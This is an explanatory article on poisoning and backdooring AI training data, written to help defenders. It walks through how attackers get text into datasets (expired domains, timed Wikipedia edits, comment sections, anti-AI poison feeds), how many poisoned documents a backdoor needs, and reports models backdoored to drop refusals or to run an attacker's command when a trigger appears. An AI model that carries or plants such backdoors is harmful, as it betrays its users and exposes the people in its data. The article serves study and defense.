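# Data poisoning, backdoors and breaches of AI training data: how the attacks work and how to protect the people in the data

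## How training data shape a model, and how an attacker can use that

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the AI model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. It is the best-known kind of training-time attack, which is any tampering with the data, starting weights or code used to make a model. Attacks that use only the inputs to a finished model, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules, are not training-time attacks. Researchers described the first poisoning attacks in the 2000s, against spam filters and programs that detect computer worms. Poisoning now also threatens image classifiers, medical and financial models, and the large language models behind chatbots.

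The harm can fall on people who had no part in making the model and have never used it. Data protection law calls a living person to whom data relates a "data subject". A data subject may be a patient whose notes are in a hospital's training set, or someone who posted on a forum fifteen years ago.

### Training as repeated small adjustments

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. At the start of training, the weights produce useless answers. The training program runs some examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far each output is from the desired answer, and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It changes each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next examples. For an image classifier, the desired answer is a label such as "stop sign".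 For a language model, it is the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text that somebody wrote.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put the goal in one line:

Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ its correct label, F the network, Θ its weights and L the loss. The program looks for the weights that minimize the total error over all examples, but in practice it finds only an approximation.

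For security, the sum is the important part of the formula. Each example adds one term, and the procedure treats all terms alike, whoever supplied them. If someone contributes a few hundred examples, the weights will shift to fit them as long as this does not add much error on the other examples. When the planted examples share some odd feature that legitimate examples lack, the added error is very small, because a large network can fit both.

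Developers validate a model by measuring its accuracy on examples kept out of training. Validation catches general damage to the model, but it cannot catch misbehaviour that depends on a feature absent from every validation example.

### From collection to deployment, and where people come in

A language model is built in several stages, often run by different organisations. The first is collecting data, mostly by copying public web pages. The next and largest is pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token. Pretraining can take more text than any staff could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget.

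Pretraining produces a base model, and fine-tuning makes it useful by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a chatbot, people write example answers and rank competing ones, and the developer trains the model towards the answers people prefer. A hospital or a bank more often downloads somebody else's base model and fine-tunes it on its own records. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, group the dangers by when they occur: tampering with the base model before fine-tuning, with the data during it, or afterwards with adapters, which are small files of extra weights that people share online. After deployment, some systems keep learning from what users send them.

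Personal data enter at nearly all of these points. Web pages contain names, addresses, court reports and quarrels. If a provider trains on chatbot conversations, the data include what users confide about themselves and about relatives, employees and former partners. Medical and financial records enter during fine-tuning, usually in small datasets where each record has more influence on the model.

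Contractors who write training examples are a less obvious source. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* cites a Wired report that OpenAI and the firm Handshake AI have asked contractors for real files from past and current jobs, along with the request that prompted each piece of work. These files can easily name clients and colleagues who did not agree to this use. OpenAI supplied a tool to help contractors anonymise the material, so protecting those people seems to depend partly on each contractor's care.

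### The early attacks

The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that one bad training example could do a lot of damage. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, in this case two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The researchers added one mislabelled digit to the classifier's 100 training images and altered its pixels step by step in whichever direction raised the classifier's error on other images. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image did much less damage without the pixel changes.

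The experiment used only a hundred training images, and the attacker knew all of them, which Biggio and colleagues themselves call a generally unrealistic assumption. They also made an observation that has held up better, that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data to it.

Validation would have exposed that attack, since the whole classifier got worse. Gu and colleagues avoided this with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In their simplest test, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The tampered network's error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's. With the pixel present, it gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time. The attack still worked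 when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. The share of the training data that the attacker supplied is called the poison rate, and it can be measured in records, as here, or in tokens.

The researchers then tested American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. The share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended is called the attack success rate. Average accuracy on signs without a sticker stayed within three percentage points of the 90% achieved by a network trained on clean data. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

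The last experiment should worry anyone who downloads models. The researchers took a backdoored network for American signs, which classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one retrained from a clean original. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the trigger was present, so the backdoor had survived, though much weakened.

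Gu and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker ran the training, which gives far more control than a stranger has by slipping records into a dataset. Attack success rates, including theirs, are also only weak evidence about models other than the ones tested. When Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks on current language models under equal conditions, some that had succeeded on earlier models no longer worked. A backdoor reported to carry over almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed entirely in models of one to four billion weights.

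Triggers have also become subtler. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe early attacks triggered by a planted string such as "cf" and later ones triggered by features such as a certain sentence structure, which a search for suspicious words would not find.

There are fewer cases outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and took it down within a day after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues, who recount both incidents, consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They also note that a person with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for large models,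 which suggests that poisoning is less difficult when models are trained on web data.

### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker wants

Most training-time attacks can be classified by what the attacker can change (the data, the base model, or the training code) and by the attacker's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues divide purposes by the property the attacker breaks. An availability attack makes the model perform too poorly to use. An integrity attack makes it give answers the attacker has chosen, either on a few selected inputs (targeted poisoning) or on any input that contains a trigger (a backdoor). A privacy attack extracts restricted information. For generative models, they add a fourth purpose, misuse, which means bypassing the developer's safety restrictions.

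The table gives one example for each combination. Some are attacks that researchers have built and others are plain illustrations.

| The attacker wants | by changing the data | by changing the base model | by changing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a worse model | Spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter starts to block real mail | Damaging updates from one participant in a jointly trained model | Rigged randomness in training, which lowers accuracy on chosen classes |
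| one wrong answer | A few false records that mark one loan applicant as a fraudster | A shared model with a false claim about one person edited into its weights | A data loader that swaps the label on one chosen record |
| a backdoor | Stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed limits | A downloaded sign reader whose trigger survives retraining | A change to the network's structure that makes it react to a trigger |
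| other people's records | Planted text that makes the model likelier to repeat a neighbouring record | A base model built to retain the notes on which a hospital fine-tunes it | A tampered library that copies the dataset to an outsider |

Which cell deserves attention depends on how an organisation builds its model. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes faces little risk from strangers writing into those notes, and more from the model it downloaded. A company that trains from scratch on scraped web pages faces more risk from strangers writing into those pages than from a downloaded model.

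Fendley and colleagues point out that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to training data, while others also use it for giving the victim a model that has already been tampered with. The distinction matters because even a perfect check of one's own data does not protect against a tampered base model.

The bottom row of the table also involves both integrity and confidentiality, which security people normally separate. Integrity means that the data and model are as their owner intended, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can see them. In an ordinary database, someone who can add records but not read them learns nothing about anyone else, so a loss of integrity leaves confidentiality intact. Training weakens that separation because it fits a single set of weights to everybody's records, and the finished model then answers questions, often from the public. An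 attacker who writes some of the records can influence how strongly the model memorises the others, and can then query the model for them.

For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under both privacy compromises and integrity violations in NIST's taxonomy. They also cite experiments in which poisoning made it easier to work out what share of a training set had some sensitive attribute. Privacy poisoning is data poisoning meant to make a model leak records that others contributed. In a privacy backdoor, the attacker instead prepares a base model to capture or leak the data someone later uses to fine-tune it.

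### Three ways a person gets hurt

The most direct harm comes from a corrupted output, such as when a poisoned credit model turns down an applicant or a chatbot repeats a planted lie about a named doctor. The victim doesn't have to appear in the training data, and keeping the dataset secret would not have protected them.

People can also be harmed when a model leaks information about them, but only if their data were in its training set. The mildest form of leak is membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model to work out whether a given record was in its training data. This is possible because training lowers the model's loss on the records it is trained on. A simple version of the attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If the model comes from a study of patients with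 a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was used to train it reveals that she has the disease.

Training-data extraction goes further and recovers the content of records. With language models, the attacker supplies the beginning of a text and lets the model continue, which sometimes produces email addresses, phone numbers or locations from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that such attacks work better on larger models and when the attacker already knows more, so a person's acquaintances may be better placed than strangers to extract their data. Neither attack requires poisoning, though poisoning may make the leak worse.

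The dataset itself can also be stolen or exposed without involving the model. Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through a compromise of LiteLLM, a third-party software tool. Within weeks, contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal reported that the data allegedly exposed included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers (Bindley, 2026, *USA*).

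Theft of the training files and leaks through the model need different defences. Encrypting the stored files can stop a thief from reading them, but it doesn't prevent a trained model from reproducing their contents. Differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model, reduces leaks through the model but doesn't protect the data once somebody has copied the files.

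### How to read a detection rate

Membership inference sorts records into those that were in the training data and those that were not, and a screen for poisoned data sorts them into poisoned and clean. Two rates describe how well either test works. The true-positive rate is the share of training records, or of poisoned records, that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of all other records that it flags.

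Suppose a clinic has trained a model on 1,000 patients, and somebody tests 100,000 local people, including all the patients, for membership in the training data. Test A has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 500 patients and 9,900 other people, so less than 5% of its flags are correct. Test B has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 100 patients and 99 other people, so about half of its flags are correct. Test B is therefore the one that exposes patients, although its true-positive rate is a fifth of test A's.

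A membership test can be barely better than guessing on average and still fully expose a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore argues for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Some earlier work had reported results at false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, which are too high to mean much in practice. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack that relies on low loss alone identified no members. More recent work, such as *LeakBoost* (2026), also reports the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. When a developer announces only an average result, the figure to ask for is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

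The same arithmetic applies to screening for poisoned records. If an attacker planted 100 of a million records, a screen with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 90 of them, miss 10, and flag 9,999 clean records. A developer with a web scrape can discard every flagged record and lose only about 1% of the data. But fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct, so a flag would be worthless as grounds for accusing a contributor.

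## Finding out who can write to the training data

The first step in protecting a training dataset is to list every source of data and establish who can add to it or change it, when they can do so, and what checks the data goes through before it reaches the model. With that list, a screen that raises a hundred false alarms for each poisoned record becomes much more useful, because its user already knows which records strangers could have written. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly recommends vetting sources and tracking provenance, meaning each item's origin and every later change to it.

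Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes copies of billions of web pages, and many developers start from them. Anyone who can put text on a page its crawler visits can write to that archive, so naming Common Crawl as the supplier does not identify everyone who can write to the training data.

| Source | Who can write to it | When | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, commenters, intruders | Until the crawler's visit | Automatic filters for language and quality |
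| List of web addresses | Whoever owns each domain on the day of download | For as long as people use the list | A file fingerprint, if the publisher supplies one and the downloader checks it |
| Wiki snapshot | Anyone who can edit | Until the copying of the page | Volunteer editors, who may come too late |
| User conversations | Anyone with an account, and the authors of whatever users paste in | Until the next training run | Abuse filters and sampling |
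| Paid annotators | Contractors, and anyone with their log-in | During the project | Spot checks, second opinions |
| Synthetic data | Authors of the texts that a model rewrites, and whoever supplies the model | At each new batch | Often only the filters on the original texts |

### Expired domains and predictable snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could do this.

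Some datasets, such as LAION-400M, list the web addresses and captions of images but don't include the images themselves. LAION-400M lists about 400 million. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the dataset's publisher did. If a domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve a different image, which the dataset will still pair with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 in LAION-400M.

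They then tested the effect of poisoning fewer images, which they replaced only in their own copy of the dataset. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the records, the trained model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases. The same number made a safety filter classify a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time.

The oldest lists had the highest share of links to expired domains, and three of them were collections of faces, each labelled with a person's name. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of public figures, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, so someone who bought one of those domains could have put a different face under a public figure's name.

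People were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for evidence that anybody had used the attack, and found none. Only one domain had changed both owner and images, and a domain dealer was using it to show adverts.

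The other weakness was in Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. Pages were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit one just before its turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records, without editing anything themselves, that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They doubt that anyone could do this on such a scale, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans offenders, but those limits would do little to stop someone who wanted to change a single person's biography.

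The fixes were only partial. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check works, but ordinary resizing and re-encoding can also break a match. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who insists on the check therefore loses well over half of the available images, most of them presumably harmless. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

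For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. They told Wikipedia about the problem and the proposals, but that doesn't mean the proposals were adopted, so anyone who trains on a snapshot still needs to find out how its maker produced it.

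### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, while 97% of the documents available for it come from Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at something far more widespread, the comment section. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text which a stranger tries to post on a crawled page ends up in the training data:

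P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each probability is conditional on success at the stages before it.

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard program that extracts plain text from web pages. The extracted text contained the poison in 71.9% of cases.

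The third term covers the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, which leaves 5.5%. The whole estimate is then:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%

Other researchers had earlier planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 / 0.00134) to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily reach that many.

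Adverts failed as a route into the training data, even though they too put strangers' words on other people's pages, and on far more of them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text adverts. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another domain, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic suggestions or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written. The study covered only adverts that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and prints as ordinary text.

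### How far to trust the 186,000

The figure counts every page tried, but 96.6% of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker can see that at once and skip them. If only pages with a comment section are counted, the number falls to 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, which makes the attack look much more practical.

Other considerations push the number of attempts needed back up. In a different sample from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 of them, or 23%, took posts without an account. If only those pages count, the inclusion rate drops to about 0.03% and the attacker needs some 820,000 attempts. For good ethical reasons, the researchers also tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common software for such pages, and not on live websites. They used the default settings, which allow anonymous comments.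 The formula has no term for a spam filter that blocks the comment or a moderator who deletes it before the crawler comes. I expect both to matter a good deal on well-run sites and much less on abandoned blogs.

Whether a comment gets through the filters seems to depend mostly on the page around it. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, not far above the 5.5% for pages with poisoned ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not significantly improve. An inventory should therefore not list a quality filter as a check on commenters.

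The larger difficulty is that the earlier experiment used documents made for the purpose, whereas each poisoned comment sits on a page about something else. Two hundred and fifty comments of 37.5 words come to only about 9,400 words. In their own training runs, Graf and colleagues set the poison rate by tokens, and the lowest rate they used was 0.001%. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even that rate means about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At roughly 50 tokens a comment, an attacker would need about 10,000 surviving comments to reach that rate, forty times the 250.

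Those runs tested whether poison could make a model favour one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. An unpoisoned model of the largest size favoured the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. That rose to 63.7% at a poison rate of 0.001% and 71.5% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned models at 53.6% and 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean model. Those gaps are smaller than the differences between clean fine-tuned models of different sizes. Comments can plausibly reach a training dataset and bias a base model, but the evidence that the bias survives in a finished chatbot is weak.

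### Synthetic data, conversations and annotators

Synthetic data often consist of web pages that a model has rephrased, so people who can write to those pages can still influence the training data. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived on 1.2% of the pages, the trigger in a set of jailbreak examples on 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another on 65.3%. Rewriting is thus a fair defence against odd-looking triggers but a poor one against plain falsehoods, which come out in better English and without any sign that a commenter wrote them. Each synthetic record therefore needs a link to the page it came from.

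When a developer trains on user conversations, people without accounts can also write to the training data, because users paste in other people's emails, documents and web pages. A user who presses "thumbs up" is also writing to the training data if the developer trains on ratings. Microsoft's Tay learned directly from its users, and a coordinated group of them got it to post offensive messages. Most developers now collect conversations first and train later, which gives them time to check the data before training. Limiting how much one account can contribute gives only partial protection, because one person can open many accounts.

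Paid annotators are fewer, but each supplies a larger share of a smaller dataset, and researchers have shown that poisoning can work through crowdsourced fine-tuning data. It is useful to know whether a second person sees each item, whether contractors can pass the work to a friend or a chatbot, and whether the developer can find everything a worker wrote if that worker turns out to be dishonest. A pseudonymous worker number is enough to trace a worker's items, and it keeps annotators' names out of the dataset.

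### The campaigns of 2026

Some people now poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty text and code to feed to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement hopes to give future models enough false material to make them less useful.

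The best evidence of how far this has gone comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 by hand. Of those 322, 68% contained false facts, broken logic, or code that used nonexistent functions or misused real ones. They also found 14 documents from the service in Common Crawl. In FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, they found one page from a different tool, which traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense.

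Zhang and colleagues measured whether the material reaches datasets, but not how it affects a model. Fourteen documents with ordinary-looking mistakes seem unlikely to have any effect among billions of pages that already contain many mistakes. Their test of filters is more worrying, because a public filtering pipeline for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline evidently checks the form of code and not whether the code is correct. However, it takes its files from code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

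Poison Fountain also makes it harder to identify who is writing to the training data. Participating sites forward crawlers to a central feed, so a hundred domains may have one author. Between February and June, the developer announced 11 new versions, each of which took effect without any action by site owners.

In the other well-known campaign, described in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit community with 46,000 followers post false stories in the hope that AI systems will pick them up. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated one of their inventions, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the community because its posts were clearly satire. Satire that may be obvious to a person reading the forum is much less obvious in a post scraped without its surroundings.

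The rabies answer looks like a case of poisoned search rather than poisoned training. A search assistant fetches pages when someone asks a question and has a model summarise them, so a false page can produce a false answer without changing the model's weights. Search also seems to explain a case in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. It quotes a journalist who published a page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours, far too soon for retraining to be a likely cause. Companies use the method too. Peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum to influence answers from ChatGPT and Google, according to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026).

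One way to tell whether a false claim came from web search or from the model's training is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a web page, and the person it concerns should try to get the page corrected or removed. If it remains, it is probably in the model's weights, and only the developer can remove it. None of these cases shows that a campaign has changed a trained model. But crawlers can still collect the pages, so a false story that affects only search today may be in next year's training data.

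### An entry from an inventory

The entry below is for a fictional developer, and its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl, one named release, English pages |
| Use | Pretraining, 61% of tokens |
| Who can write to it | Site owners; anyone who can comment on or edit a page; outside services that supply a page's text |
| When | Until the crawler's visit; for the 2% of pages that staff downloaded again, until 9 March |
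| Checks | Address blocklist, language filter, quality classifier |
| What the checks miss | Comments on acceptable pages; fluent text that is false |
| People in the data | Anyone named in news, court reports or forums; most do not know |
| Fixed copy | Yes, with a hash for each file, since 12 March |
| Data made from it | One synthetic dataset, with the original address on each record |
| Next step | Separate comments from main text before filtering |
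| Responsible | A named engineer, who reviews the entry before each training run |

Graf and colleagues recommend the next step in this entry. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added user text as higher risk.

An inventory can look tidy and still have holes. The simplest test is to add up the tokens of all the entries and compare the total with what the training program actually read. Other signs need a closer look:

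- An entry stops at a dataset's name. Carlini and colleagues found that people seldom download the largest image lists whole and more often use subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from a larger list. Whoever controls a domain in the larger list can write to the subset too.
- Captions, labels and ratings have no entries of their own, although different people often write them.
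- Nobody knows the date of a download, or two downloads of the same list differ and nobody can explain why.
- The "checks" field just reads "filtered". An entry should state what the filter looks for and what share of the data it removes.
- Engineers remember a small dataset that they added late to fix a weakness in the model, and it isn't on the list.

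## Estimating how much poison a backdoor needs

Once an inventory shows which records strangers could have written, the next step is to estimate how many such records it would take to plant a backdoor. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the dataset, and that a few hundred can be enough. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the dataset, which was reassuring because even 0.1% of a web-scale dataset is more text than most attackers could place.

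### How a trigger becomes linked to a behaviour

Suppose a few hundred documents in a pretraining dataset contain an odd string of characters, always followed by gibberish. On the first of these documents, the model gives the gibberish a very low probability, so the loss is high and the training program adjusts the weights to make gibberish slightly more likely. Part of that adjustment makes gibberish more likely after any text, and the next ordinary documents reverse it because they don't continue with gibberish. The part that depends on the odd string remains, because ordinary documents don't contain the string and so produce no error that would reverse it. Each further poisoned document adds to this remaining part.

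This also explains why ordinary performance hardly declines. A false claim about a well-known subject is probably harder to plant, because many ordinary pages contradict it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. Their data form two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. To backdoor a purely linear classifier, the attacker needs a trigger strength proportional to π^(−1/2), so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger must be ten times stronger. A model that can form new features, as neural networks do, builds a detector for the trigger. The strength needed is then proportional to only π^(−1/4), so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger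 must be about three times stronger.

In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², the square of the poison rate, which is about one in ten thousand when the poison rate is 1%. The change is this small because the poison moves the decision boundary towards one class and away from the other, so to a first approximation the gain in accuracy on one class cancels the loss on the other. Experiments on three standard image datasets showed the same advantage for feature learning.

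The theory explains why backdoors need so few poisoned examples, but it doesn't predict that a fixed number will always be enough. With twenty times as much clean data and the same amount of poison, the attacker would need a trigger about twice as strong.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

The 250-document target that Graf and colleagues used in HALFLIFE comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Larger models generally got more text, at about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

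The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless. Researchers can measure it in a base model straight away, whereas many of the more dangerous behaviours show up only after fine-tuning.

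They scored the output by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicates visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, though perhaps narrowly, because the charts Anthropic published with the study show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

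The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text had no visible protective effect.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, but the attack needed more samples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters, which would fit the mechanism described above.

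Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In that case, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes.

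The developer's training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each training step. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, an attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. A threshold measured under one set of training settings may therefore not hold under another.

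Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviours need more poison and whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic later training. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the trend continues in larger models. The company also argues that getting any text into a dataset was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they needed. It notes that an attacker sure of placing one page could make that page longer.

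### A backdoor that runs a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They built backdoored agents that turn a user's request into computer commands and also run an attacker's command when the trigger is present. If such an agent works on a hospital's or an employer's computer, the attacker could reach any records the agent can open.

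The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. After this pretraining, they used only clean data. They fine-tuned the models on example answers, then trained them on people's preferences between answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that pass an automatic check.

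One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's own staff might include in a request. The other was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Imitation conversations showing the bad behaviour had little effect, while ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked far better. With the path trigger and the largest model, the conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time and the prose 92.7%. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web data would therefore miss the stronger attack.

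The 92.7% needs careful reading. For each test prompt the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. If a backdoor fired on 8% of tries, independently each time, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

A backdoor that usually fails can therefore still score about 93%. Hu and colleagues also report the single-try figures. The table gives both measures for the prose documents after all the clean training.

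| Trigger | Weights | At least once in 32 tries | On a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the largest model, the path trigger worked about half the time on a single try. The single-try score is better for judging the risk of one request, while the 32-try score is better for judging whether an attacker will eventually succeed against an agent that many people use all day. The single-try score also rises more steeply with model size, about seventyfold compared with sevenfold for the 32-try score.

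The two columns together also show that success depended heavily on the prompt. If the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of working on every try, whatever the prompt, it would have worked at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor must have fired repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. A test with a handful of prompts could easily miss the backdoor, even if the tester knew the trigger.

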